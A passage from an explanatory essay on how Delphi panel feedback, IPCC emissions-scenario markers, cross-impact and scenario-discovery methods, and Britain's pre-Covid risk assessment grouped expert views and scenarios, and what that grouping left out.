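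*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) tested feedback on real panels of patients and health professionals. The panels were choosing what to measure in trials of bowel cancer surgery and breast reconstruction, and what to tell patients before surgery for oesophageal cancer. Participants scored each item from 1 to 9. Before the second round, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either their own group's average scores or separate averages for patients and professionals. The breast study showed the percentage of high scores instead of averages. Altogether, 675 people completed both rounds.

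Most groups rescored about half the items, whichever feedback they saw, but the direction of the changes depended on the feedback. Patients and professionals who had seen each other's scores agreed more often on which items to keep:

| Study | Agreement after own group's scores only | Agreement after both groups' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
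| Oesophageal cancer | 65% | 78% |

The spread of scores also narrowed in the oesophageal study, where the average standard deviation fell from 1.81 to 1.37 among people who saw both groups' scores and from 1.88 to 1.69 among those who saw only their own group's. In the breast study, where the two groups had agreed on most items from the start, the spread hardly changed under either condition.

Convergence can remove items that one group considers essential. In the first round of the bowel cancer study, patients gave passing blood an average score of 7, and professionals gave it 5. Among patients who then saw only other patients' scores, 79% rated it essential. Among those who also saw the professionals' scores, 55% did, which is below the 70% needed to keep an item. Patients were randomly assigned to these groups, so extra time to think can't explain the gap, although with so many items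 some differences will arise by chance. Simple conformity doesn't explain every result. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients did, yet only 56% of patients who saw the professionals' scores called it essential, compared with 74% of those who didn't.

Numerical summaries may move panellists toward agreement. Brookes and colleagues cite an experiment by Meijering and Tobi, who gave some panellists only the reasons for others' answers and gave the rest summary statistics as well. Both groups changed their answers by similar amounts, but those who saw only reasons ended up agreeing less. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* also found substantial social influence in a laboratory version of Delphi when participants saw only a summary of the group's answers.

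### Whether dissenters leave

If dissenters leave between rounds, even a modest loss of panellists can lift an item over the threshold for consensus. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and 65 of 100 panellists rate an item essential. If five of those 65 and ten of the other 35 leave before the next round, 60 of the remaining 85 support the item, or 70.6%. A loss of 15% is ordinary, since the medical panels in the three trials lost between 11% and 26%.

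The evidence that dissenters drop out more often is limited. Bardecki reported in 1984 that panellists with more extreme views were more likely to leave, but the published account didn't describe much of the study. Later works such as *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* raise this only as a possibility, and Schifano and Niederberger found that the studies they reviewed usually didn't discuss why people had left.

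*Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, whose panel shrank from 74 people to 38, compared the first-round scores of those who stayed and those who left and found no difference. But with groups this small and a significance threshold of 0.001, the averages would have had to differ by nearly a full standard deviation for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

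Comparing averages is also the wrong test for whether a panel has lost its extreme views. If half the leavers had scored everything very high and half very low, their average could match that of the stayers exactly, even though the panel had lost both extremes. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* has the same problem, because it plotted each participant's average first-round score and compared those who completed the second round with those who didn't. A better check would measure how far each person's answers were from the group median on each item, then test whether that distance predicts who leaves. Any organiser who has kept the first-round answers can do this.

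### Learning or giving in

Experts can converge for good reasons. Delphi panellists are shown one another's answers because some of them know things the others don't, and a panellist who had misread the question ought to change their answer. In *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change*, researchers sorted 2,298 reasons that Delphi participants had given for changing a score. The most common, with 482 mentions, was having had time to reflect. Another 424 involved seeing the matter from someone else's perspective, and participants attributed 291 of those to seeing other people's scores. By their own account, much of the change came from thinking rather than conforming, but people may not notice that they are conforming, and few would report it.

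Even a bare count of opinions can be evidence. Suppose each person independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. A panellist who sees four answers against her and two in her favour should count her own as a third. The odds that the majority is right are then

(0.6/0.4)^(4 − 3) = 1.5

which is a 60% chance. If she sees twelve against and six in favour, the odds are 1.5^(12 − 7), or about 7.6, which is an 88% chance. The proportions in the feedback are identical, and she has heard no new argument, yet she has a much better reason to switch. The pattern in the 2023 experiment, where people gave way more often as groups grew from 10 to 19, could therefore be partly sensible.

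The calculation holds only if the experts judge independently and are right more often than not. Twelve experts who trained in the same departments and read the same papers may share the same mistake, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than one expert's opinion. If each expert has only a 40% chance of being correct, as can happen with a misleading question, a majority of twelve against seven has about a 12% chance of being right. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, add that a panellist's confidence may reflect status instead of expertise.

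To tell learning from conformity, researchers need to ask questions with known answers and compare minorities who were right with minorities who were wrong. If people are learning, the mistaken ones should switch more often. The football study comes closest to this test. It found that people moved towards the majority whether or not the majority was right, which suggests conformity. The 2023 experiment scored each change as +1 for an improvement and −1 for the reverse. It added up each person's scores over all ten questions because someone who starts out right on a single question can only get worse. A control group that answers twice without feedback would show how much change comes from reflection alone.

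None of this works directly for a scenario set in 2050, or for the medical panels, where no item is objectively correct. An organiser could include some questions that will resolve within months and see whether the panel's changes of mind improve those answers. It would also help to compare the clusters from the first and last rounds. If a group of dissenters has disappeared, the organiser can ask its former members whether an argument persuaded them or they got tired of being outnumbered. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate in mixed groups where something protects the minority view.

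### What grouping people preserves

Grouping people by their answers preserves combinations of answers. Each of Tapio's scenarios starts from forecasts that particular organisations made for all three quantities together, whereas separate medians can describe a future that nobody on the panel believes in. Grouping by answers also keeps most of the spread in whatever the analyst measured. With three groups in the invented panel, the group averages retain about 97% of the variance in both traffic and emissions. When analysts sort scenarios by subject, the group averages can retain none of it.

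The guarantee covers only the variables used to calculate the distance. Experts in the same group can have different reasons for their forecasts, and a cause that several groups mention, such as fuel prices, gets no scenario of its own. A group's size is also a poor guide to how likely its forecast is, because it depends on whom the organiser invited. In Tapio's study, inviting more road hauliers could have enlarged one cluster without making its forecast more likely. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for clinical trials, makes a similar point about pooled scores, which hide differences between patients and professionals and vary with how many of each take part.

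Tail risks can disappear even if every dissenter stays on the panel and keeps their view. Tapio asked panellists for a probable future and a preferable one, and a rare disaster is neither. F's forecast of a 30% fall in traffic is a minority view about what will probably happen, not an outcome that everyone considers possible but unlikely. If all six panellists thought there was a 1% chance of an oil embargo that halved traffic, none of them would include it in their probable future, and no choice of cut-off would produce a scenario that contained it.

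## Climate emissions scenarios: forty futures in four families

Tapio started with forecasts and derived the groups from the numbers. In the late 1990s, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did the reverse. Its writing team first agreed on four stories about the 21st century, and modellers then turned each story into numbers. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) summarises the resulting 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, sorted into four families. Most later climate modelling used a few of the 40, called markers, to represent the rest. The IPCC published emissions figures for the families as well as the markers, so a reader can calculate how much of the range the markers left out.

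### Four stories and six models

The IPCC calls each story a storyline. In A1, economies grow very fast, poor regions catch up with rich ones and the world's population peaks mid-century. In A2, regions develop separately, population keeps rising and new technology spreads slowly. B1 has the same population as A1, but its economy shifts towards services and clean technology. B2 relies on local solutions, with moderate growth. The team's instructions ruled out scenarios that assumed new climate policies, and the team assigned no probabilities to the scenarios.

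Six modelling teams then produced 40 numerical versions of the storylines, and the versions of each storyline form a family. The A1 family has three groups, which differ in their energy supply. A1FI relies heavily on fossil fuels, A1T mostly avoids them, and A1B uses a balance of sources. The table gives total carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 to 2100, in billions of tonnes of carbon.

| Group | Scenarios | Illustrative scenario | Range of the group |
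|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 6 | 2,189 | 2,127–2,538 |
| A1B | 8 | 1,499 (marker) | 1,301–2,073 |
| A1T | 3 | 1,068 | 1,049–1,113 |
| A2 | 6 | 1,862 (marker) | 1,352–1,938 |
| B1 | 9 | 983 (marker) | 772–1,390 |
| B2 | 8 | 1,164 (marker) | 1,164–1,686 |

The markers exist because users asked for a manageable number of scenarios. The modelling teams agreed on one for each family, and the IPCC describes these as perhaps "first among equals". The teams chose each marker to illustrate a storyline, not to represent the middle of its family's range. B2's marker has the lowest emissions in its family, and A2's is close to the highest in its family.

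### Why two axes

Scenario planners often pick the two uncertainties they consider most important and draw them as crossing axes. The four quadrants give four futures that are easy to remember and tell apart. In the IPCC's version, one axis runs from a global to a regional orientation, and the other from economic to environmental priorities. A1 is global and economic, A2 regional and economic, B1 global and environmental, and B2 regional and environmental.

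The team wrote the storylines from its knowledge of the literature and its members' own experience, rather than deriving them from the axes. The IPCC includes this simple classification only as an illustration, and records "considerable resistance" to it within the team. According to the IPCC's *Narrative Storylines and Scenario Quantifications*, the team chose four because it wanted the fewest scenarios that would still test policies against very different futures. Two would not have shown how many forces shape emissions, more than four would have complicated the work, and an odd number might have suggested that the middle one was the most likely.

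Neither axis describes energy technology, but according to the IPCC, varying the energy system within A1 changed emissions almost as much as varying the other main drivers, such as population and economic growth. A1 occupies a single quadrant, but its 17 scenarios run from 1,049 to 2,538 billion tonnes, which is 84% of the full range. The families also overlap, and a total of 1,370 billion tonnes is within the range of all four. Knowing a scenario's quadrant therefore tells you little about its emissions. The team considered similar energy variants for the other families but mostly left them out to limit the number of scenarios.

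The team partly made up for this by sorting the same 40 scenarios again, into four classes by total emissions. Climate modellers can use the emissions classes, while researchers who study how societies would cope with warming can compare different societies with similar emissions. Koessler and Schuett later advised companies to do the same by keeping at least two complementary taxonomies.

### What the markers covered

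Total emissions across all 40 scenarios range from 772 to 2,538 billion tonnes of carbon. The four markers range from 983 to 1,862, which covers half of that span. Most of the other half is above the highest marker, as are at least eight of the 40 scenarios, including all six in A1FI. The highest scenario exceeds the highest marker by 676 billion tonnes. In 2021 the IPCC estimated about 1.65°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, so this difference corresponds to about 1.1°C.

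The range narrowed further when climate modellers began to use the scenarios. A full climate model takes a lot of computer time, and the IPCC did not approve the scenarios until March 2000, too late for its 2001 assessment. Modellers had to work from draft markers, and the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 says that most groups could run only A2 and B2. The final versions of those two cover 40% of the full range. For the next assessment, the IPCC (2007) used full-model results for B1, A1B and A2, and estimated average warming under the other three illustrative scenarios by scaling the A1B results up or down.

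The highest-emission group appeared in both assessments, but mainly through simpler calculations. In 2001 a simple climate model, tuned to match the full models, covered all six illustrative scenarios. This approach may be good enough for average global temperature, but it is less reliable for anything that responds abruptly to extreme warming, because scaling up from a moderate scenario depends on the climate responding in much the same way at higher emissions.

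Governments, not scientists, put A1FI among the recommended scenarios. For *Why six baseline scenarios?*, Girod (2006) interviewed members of the writing team and searched the archive of review comments. Without the final plenary, where governments approve the text, the IPCC would have recommended the four markers as the smallest set to use. The plenary added A1FI and A1T, making six, and so restored an extreme outcome, raising the top of the recommended range from 1,862 to 2,189. It also merged two fossil-fuel groups, one based on coal and the other on oil and gas, which removed a distinction between causes.

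Girod does not regard the wider range as an improvement. Girod compared the scenarios with 75 others from the literature and concluded that emissions in A1T and B1 are too low for futures without climate policy, because both scenarios implicitly assume measures that would serve the same purpose. The plain labels made this easier to miss. The IPCC says it avoided titles because none captured a whole storyline, but Girod found that the team also feared governments would not agree on them. Girod argues that if B1 had been called "sustainability", users would have seen that it did not represent a world without intervention.

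Some futures are missing from all 40 scenarios, so no choice of markers could have included them. The IPCC says it excluded only "outlying" surprise and disaster scenarios. That word fits poorly with its fuller account, which describes catastrophic futures as prominent in the literature and lists about a dozen, with names such as "Barbarization" and "New World Disorder". The team reasoned that an economic collapse might keep emissions low, and that people living through one would have more urgent problems than climate change. This is a fair reason to leave collapse out of a study of emissions, but other researchers used the same scenarios to study the damage from climate change, and a poor, divided world could suffer badly from even moderate warming.

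### Testing whether a future hangs together

The writing team used its own judgement to decide which combinations of population, growth and technology made sense. Cross-impact balance analysis breaks that judgement into small parts and checks every combination. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* describes the method, which its researchers developed at the University of Stuttgart. As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts choose the main factors in a system, list the states each factor can take, and score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits the states of the other factors. The scores can come from experts or published research.

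Suppose a panel considers three factors with two states each: economic growth (fast or slow), energy (fossil or clean) and environmental policy (weak or strong). Each row of this invented table shows how one state influences the other two factors.

| State | Growth: + fast, − slow | Energy: + fossil, − clean | Policy: + weak, − strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | | +2 | −1 |
| Slow growth | | −1 | +1 |
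| Fossil energy | +2 | | +3 |
| Clean energy | +1 | | −3 |
| Weak policy | +1 | +1 | |
| Strong policy | −1 | −1 | |

In the first row, fast growth promotes fossil energy fairly strongly, because demand rises quickly, and promotes strong policy slightly, because richer voters want cleaner air.

To test a combination, the analyst adds up each column across the rows for its three states. For fast growth, fossil energy and weak policy, the growth column totals +3 (+2 from fossil energy and +1 from weak policy), which favours fast growth. The energy column totals +3 (+2 + 1), which favours fossil energy, and the policy column totals +2 (−1 + 3), which favours weak policy. Every total favours the state already in the combination, so the combination is self-consistent.

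The combination fails if clean energy replaces fossil energy and strong policy replaces weak policy. Growth gets +1 − 1 = 0, which favours neither state and counts as a pass. Policy gets −1 − 3 = −4, which favours strong policy and also passes. But energy gets +2 − 1 = +1, which favours fossil fuels instead of clean energy, because the push towards fossil fuels from fast growth is larger than the push away from them from strong policy.

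Only two of the eight possible combinations pass: fast growth with fossil energy and weak policy, and slow growth with clean energy and strong policy. The first would still pass if any one score changed by a single point, but the second has a growth total of zero and could fail after one such change. If the panel scores the effect of strong policy on clean energy at 3 instead of 1, fast growth with clean energy and strong policy also passes.

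Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied the method to the IPCC's scenarios in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. They found that the storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set under-represented carbon-intensive futures. *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes in more detail the similar results of Schweizer's earlier dissertation. Very carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions possibly above any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when the scores changed. The A1T scenarios became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on the energy system, which supports Girod's suspicion that A1T depends on policies not named in its label.

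Schweizer concluded that the IPCC's scenarios are not equally plausible descriptions of long-term trends, although the IPCC had called them equally sound. The test identifies a loss that occurred before anyone chose a marker. If the writing team imagined too few carbon-intensive futures, even a reader with all 40 scenarios would have too few of them. The test doesn't show that a consistent future is likely or that an inconsistent one is impossible, since the world may pass through an unstable combination on its way to a stable one.

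Analysts can also use the test to screen scenarios before modelling. Song, Zhang and Lu propose this for energy scenarios in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, because a model can produce coherent numbers from assumptions that contradict each other. But if analysts keep only the most consistent combinations of assumptions, several of them may describe much the same world. Kemp-Benedict, of the Stockholm Environment Institute, reviewed Schweizer and Kriegler's work and expected the method to be more useful alongside techniques that ensure variety.

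### Grouping cases by their bad outcomes

Scenario discovery starts from a plan and searches for the conditions under which it fails. Bryant and Lempert described a computer-assisted version in *Thinking inside the box* (2010). In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015), Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method in experiments and interviews with decision-makers. They define its scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy misses its goals. Analysts have used the method on problems such as water management and climate adaptation, according to Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery*.

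An analyst runs a computer model of the plan hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and marks the runs in which the plan fails. An algorithm then looks for a "box", a range of values for each of a few assumptions, that contains many failures and few successes. One common algorithm starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly trims off the thin slice whose removal most increases the share of failures inside.

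Analysts judge a box by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of runs inside it that are failures. A very large box has high coverage and low density, and a very small one usually has the reverse. Analysts also want a box that depends on only two or three assumptions, so that people can understand it.

Suppose the water company from the first section simulates its supply plan 1,000 times, and the plan fails in 200 runs. The algorithm finds 180 runs in which rainfall falls by more than 10% and demand rises by more than 15%, and the plan fails in 150 of them. This box has a coverage of 150/200, or 75%, and a density of 150/180, or 83%. The company can call it "dry and crowded" and plan for it.

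The coverage figure also shows that 50 failures lie outside the box. Widening the box to include smaller changes in rainfall and demand might bring in 40 of them, but the box would then contain 400 runs. Coverage would rise to 95% and density would fall to 48%. Searching the remaining failures for a second box would be better. Suppose 45 other runs combine a river flood with untested backup generators, and the plan fails in 40 of them. Together, the two boxes would also have 95% coverage, but their density would be 190/225, or 84%, and the company would learn about a separate cause of failure.

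This grouping suits tail risks better than grouping by subject because it sorts scenarios into boxes by their outcomes. Coverage also measures how much the summary leaves out, and the IPCC's markers came with no such measure. But coverage counts all failures equally. If 199 of the 200 failures each cause one unit of harm and the other causes 1,000, boxes that contain 190 minor failures have 95% coverage but account for only 16% of the harm. An analyst can prevent this by weighting each failure by its harm, or by first setting a separate threshold for catastrophe. Weighting won't help with a cause that the model doesn't include. For example, if the company never varies how well the generators work, the second box can't appear.

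### Choosing scenarios that differ

An organiser who can keep only four scenarios could choose them to differ widely, for example by picking the set whose two closest members are farthest apart. For the total emissions of the IPCC's six illustrative scenarios, three sets tie under this rule. Each contains A1B, A2 and A1FI, plus one of B1, A1T or B2. The set with B1 covers the widest range.

This set replaces one of the markers, B2, with A1FI. It covers 68% of the range of all 40 scenarios, compared with 50% for the markers, and would require no extra runs from climate modellers. Its two closest scenarios are 327 billion tonnes apart, while the two closest markers, B1 and B2, are 181 billion tonnes apart.

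The rule gives a better spread in emissions but loses other differences. B2 is the only illustrative scenario with about 10 billion people in 2100. Without it, three of the four scenarios have about 7 billion and the fourth has 15 billion, so a researcher studying food supply might prefer the original markers. Measuring distance on several variables would help, but someone must still decide how much weight to give each one, as in Tapio's cluster analysis. The rule also favours extreme scenarios, including any that result from a modelling mistake.

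*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios* (2016), by Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, combines the search for variety with the search for failures. Searching only for variety can produce scenarios that differ in ways a decision-maker doesn't care about, and searching only for failures can produce several versions of the same failure. An organiser can avoid both problems by first identifying the cases that would change a decision and then choosing a varied few of them.

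### What a short list makes possible

The IPCC had good reasons to offer only a few markers. Climate models were too slow to run all 40 scenarios, and decision-makers would have struggled to use 40 sets of results. Planning with even four scenarios is considerably better than planning around a single worst case.

A short list also lets researchers compare their results. If one team predicts 3°C of warming and another predicts 4°C from a different scenario, the difference could come from the models, the scenarios or both. If both teams use A2, it must come from the models. The IPCC observed in 2007 that the wide use of its scenarios reflected a desire for this kind of consistency across studies and regions. If every team had chosen freely from the 40 scenarios, the literature would have covered more futures, but with too few results on each to compare.

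Concentrating on a few scenarios also improved them. Modellers generally tried to reproduce each marker with at least four different models, a check that the IPCC says they had no time to run on all 40 scenarios. The markers were therefore the best tested, which gave later researchers another reason to use them and ignore the rest.

These arguments support having a short common list, but not any particular choice of scenarios for it. The varied set of four described above would have been just as short and easy to share. Because the IPCC published all 40 scenarios, other researchers with enough computer time could still use those not chosen as markers.

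### The framework that replaced the four families

Climate researchers have since replaced the four families with a framework that separates the climate from society. One part is a set of pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations, which climate modellers can use without waiting for economic scenarios. The other is a set of five descriptions of society, called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Researchers can combine each description with weaker or stronger climate policy, so the same society can lead to different amounts of warming.

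The framework still has two axes, but they now concern what a user needs to decide. One shows how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions, and the other shows how hard it would be to adapt to climate change. Four of the five societies lie towards the corners and the fifth lies in the middle, which the earlier team had avoided. A world of rival regions, where both tasks are hard, brings back some of the fragmented futures that the earlier scenarios left out. Another society combines rapid growth with fossil fuels, a kind of future that had no marker in 2000.

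The framework is still widely used. *Strengthening the climate change scenario framework*, from climatechange.ie, describes an international team's assessment of how well it works and what challenges it faces. The scenarios for the next round of climate modelling leave out the previous round's highest emissions pathway. Their designers consider it no longer plausible, given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. This is a better reason for dropping an extreme scenario than the late timing that kept A1FI out of most full climate models. In 2000 the IPCC considered A1FI as sound as any other group, but chose its illustrative scenario too late for modellers to run it.

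## Britain's risk assessment before Covid-19: two scenarios for infectious disease

Users of the IPCC's four markers could look up the other 36 scenarios, but before 2020 Britain's national risk assessment gave emergency planners only two scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic that would kill at least 750,000 people, and the other was an outbreak of a different new disease that would kill a few hundred. Covid-19 matched neither. Hallett (2024), who chairs the public inquiry into Covid-19, called the lack of a pandemic-scale coronavirus scenario a "fundamental error" in the inquiry's first findings, *Module 1 report*. This is a rare case in which a real disaster tested a grouping of risks, though it also exposed many other weaknesses in British planning.

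### How a scenario got onto the list

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, produced the national assessments. The lead department for each risk wrote a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", and the health department wrote those for human disease. Officials meant these scenarios to be challenging but plausible, and warned users not to read them as predictions. That warning may not have worked, since Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response to swine flu recorded unease that people would take such a scenario as a forecast.

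A scenario had to be informative and representative of the risk's consequences, and it had to be likely enough. In 2014 and 2016, officials excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019, they excluded anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years.

The likelihood test was easy to pass. It required a chance of 1 in 20,000 over five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, so an event expected once in a thousand years would have been a hundred times more likely than necessary. A coronavirus pandemic would almost certainly have passed, since two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had begun infecting people within the previous two decades. The requirement for a representative scenario probably did more to exclude it. Officials assumed that the influenza scenario could represent all pandemics, so a second pandemic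 scenario would have looked like a duplicate.

### The gap between the two scenarios

Hallett compares the figures in three editions of the assessment:

| Edition | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Emerging infectious disease: deaths | Emerging infectious disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
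| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The two diseases differed mainly in how far they spread. In the 2019 figures, influenza killed one person for every 40 casualties and the emerging disease killed one for every ten. The emerging disease was about four times as deadly to those who caught it, but influenza reached 16,400 times as many people. Neither scenario described a non-influenza disease that spread nationwide.

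The figures also rested on opposite assumptions about the response. Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario, reasoning that their effect would depend on the virus. In the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Part of the gap between 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from an emerging disease therefore came from these assumptions, not from the diseases themselves.

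The smaller scenario began with advice that was much less certain than the final numbers. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advises the health department, described an emerging infectious disease as "likely" and "probable", but said that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The department still needed an impact to plan for, so it took one from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which had caused one confirmed infection in Britain and no deaths. Planners received a figure of 200 deaths. The 2016 edition gave a range, but its upper end was only 1,000. If nobody could estimate the impact, the range should have extended to a pandemic.

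Britain then planned separately for the two scenarios. Its only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, was for influenza. The strategy stated that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, and aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. For small outbreaks of very dangerous diseases, NHS England had a specialist programme that relied on contact tracing and isolation. Its four treatment centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. Because contact tracing was planned only for small outbreaks, nobody had prepared to do it in a pandemic. Hallett concluded that neither set of plans covered Covid-19, and that both also lacked border screening and quarantine on a large scale.

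A grid could have exposed the problem. If the rows were influenza and other diseases, and the columns were contained outbreaks and pandemics, the cell for a pandemic of a disease other than influenza would have been empty.

The record doesn't support several departments' claim to the inquiry that Covid-19 was so unlikely that nobody could have foreseen it. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's public health laboratories, warned against assuming that another SARS outbreak would be controllable. The World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS as research priorities in 2017 and 2018, and in 2018 added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic.

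There is less evidence that the grouping hid a minority view. Experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other pandemics in the 2011 strategy. The committee's caveat, the clearest example of lost expert opinion, was an admission of ignorance that most specialists would probably have agreed with.

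### One risk, one department

Hallett also found that the assessments dealt mainly with single emergencies rather than with risks that set off or worsen one another. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote about this to Katharine Hammond, head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, in July 2019, five months before the first cases of Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan. He warned that many risks were interconnected and could amplify one another, and that the method did not capture this "sufficiently well". Hammond agreed that it was something to explore.

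The method missed the economic effects of fighting a pandemic. Infections led to restrictions, which helped shrink national output by 25% between February and April 2020, and the government borrowed heavily to support people who could not work. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that the Treasury had planned only for emergencies in which it was the lead department. It had no plan for asking people to stay at home for months. Giving each risk to one department is much like single-label coding. The health department was responsible for the pandemic, and the economic consequences of fighting it had no obvious place.

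Officials had never recorded most of these links, so their absence was not strictly a loss from clustering. Recording them is a lot of work, since the 130 or more risks in the 2019 assessment form at least 8,385 pairs, not counting chains of three or more. But officials could have started with pandemics, which they had ranked as the most serious civil emergency risk since 2005. In April 2022 a new cross-government board noted that the assessment still lacked a full analysis of the risks of lockdowns and similar measures.

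### The officials' defence

Hammond told the inquiry that no government could reasonably plan for everything. She said the scenarios were meant to identify capabilities, such as spare hospital staff or protective equipment, that the government could quickly adapt to whatever happened. The 2011 strategy likewise said its plans could be adapted for an outbreak of another disease such as SARS, which officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

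The idea is sensible up to a point. Extra hospital beds are useful in almost any epidemic, and Vallance told the inquiry that the government needed general capabilities instead of a finished plan for every possibility. But the Royal Academy of Engineering found that the method seemed to depend on the unstated assumption that capabilities built for the worst case would also work for milder, more probable versions of the same risk. This is true if the versions differ only in size, but a coronavirus also required different tools, including its own test and a way to trace very large numbers of contacts. Planning for a worse influenza pandemic would not have produced them. When Covid-19 arrived, the government abandoned the 2011 strategy instead of adapting it.

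Hammond also said that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity". This is a fair objection to writing three versions of every risk, which would have meant about 390 scenarios, but a weaker one to adding one more scenario for infectious disease, especially as the health department would have done much of the work.

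### How much of the failure came from the grouping?

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus was a smaller mistake than the "flawed doctrine" of preparing for the effects of a pandemic without trying to prevent them. Hancock had an interest in blaming the doctrine, since he had inherited it from his predecessors. But Jeremy Hunt, who held the post before him, agreed, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, said he "half" agreed.

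Influenza offers a check on Hancock's claim because it had its own scenario. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic affecting up to half the population. They found that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Britain was therefore unready even for the pandemic it had chosen to plan for, and a missing scenario cannot explain why.

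The smaller scenario did not lead to good planning either. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. In February 2016, another simulation, Exercise Alice, examined a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own outbreak. They drew up 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing on the South Korean experience. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone and never completed some of them, including the briefing.

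Ministers even asked for something close to the missing scenario. After Exercise Cygnus, a ministerial committee agreed in February 2017 that planning should draw on detailed scenarios of the different forms a pandemic could take. Officials left this out of the work plan they wrote two months later. A better list of risks would have been of little use to a government that did not carry out its own decisions, and it could not have added capacity to public services that were already nearly full.

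The grouping probably helped the doctrine survive. John Edmunds, an infectious disease modeller, attributed the failure to consider prevention to the influenza scenario itself, because it described a pandemic that ran largely unchecked. In the other scenario tracing worked, but the outbreak was too small to challenge that assumption. A scenario for a coronavirus pandemic would have forced planners to ask whether tracing could work nationally, and at what point it would fail.

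South Korea and Taiwan offer some support for this. Both had strengthened their defences after outbreaks of MERS or SARS, and both expanded testing quickly in 2020. But having been through an outbreak is a stronger reason to spend money than a scenario on paper, so the comparison doesn't show what an extra entry in the British assessment would have achieved.

A coronavirus scenario might have achieved little on its own. Under the 2011 doctrine, officials could have written one, estimated the deaths and planned for more mortuary space. Together with a duty to consider prevention, it could have made a large difference. The gap in the assessment is well documented, but nobody has measured how many deaths or how much economic damage it caused, and nobody can divide the blame in percentages from the inquiry's evidence.

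Relying on one scenario may also have slowed the response once the virus arrived. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill told the inquiry that the government had focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was and too little on what was likely to happen.

### What the engineers recommended

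The Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method in January 2021 and received the results that September. The academy consulted more than 130 people and made 13 recommendations. It published the lessons for a wider audience in April 2023.

One recommendation was to write a range of scenarios for each risk. For a flood, planners might vary the location, duration, depth and knock-on failures, such as power cuts. Hallett later suggested something similar for pandemics, with responses prepared for diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01% to 10% of those infected. If half of Britain's 67 million people caught such a disease, deaths would range from 3,350 to 3.35 million. Planners with only a single figure of 820,000 would have little idea of what response would be proportionate at either end.

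The academy also recommended giving less weight to likelihood, which is hard to estimate for events that have never happened or that depend on an attacker's intentions. It proposed testing a matrix that compares each risk's impact with how well prepared the country is for it. Planners would first write several scenarios for each risk and estimate the effects of each scenario if there were no response. They would then assess the country's readiness for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, and separately for consequences specific to one risk. Assessing shared consequences together is useful because it gives a problem common to many risks its own entry.

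Risk assessments still need to consider likelihood. Suppose two risks would do equal harm and the country is equally unprepared for both, but one has a 1% annual chance of happening and the other 0.01%. The proposed matrix would put them in the same place. The academy accepts that likelihood matters for natural hazards and for capabilities that a government can't expand quickly, but would make it a secondary consideration and might show it separately. For Covid-19, the likelihood threshold seems to have done less damage than the belief that one pandemic could represent the rest.

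The academy's third major proposal was a cross-government study of how risks and the plans for them depend on one another. Cross-impact methods like those in the previous section could help, though the academy warns that such links are very hard to quantify.

### The reforms up to 2026

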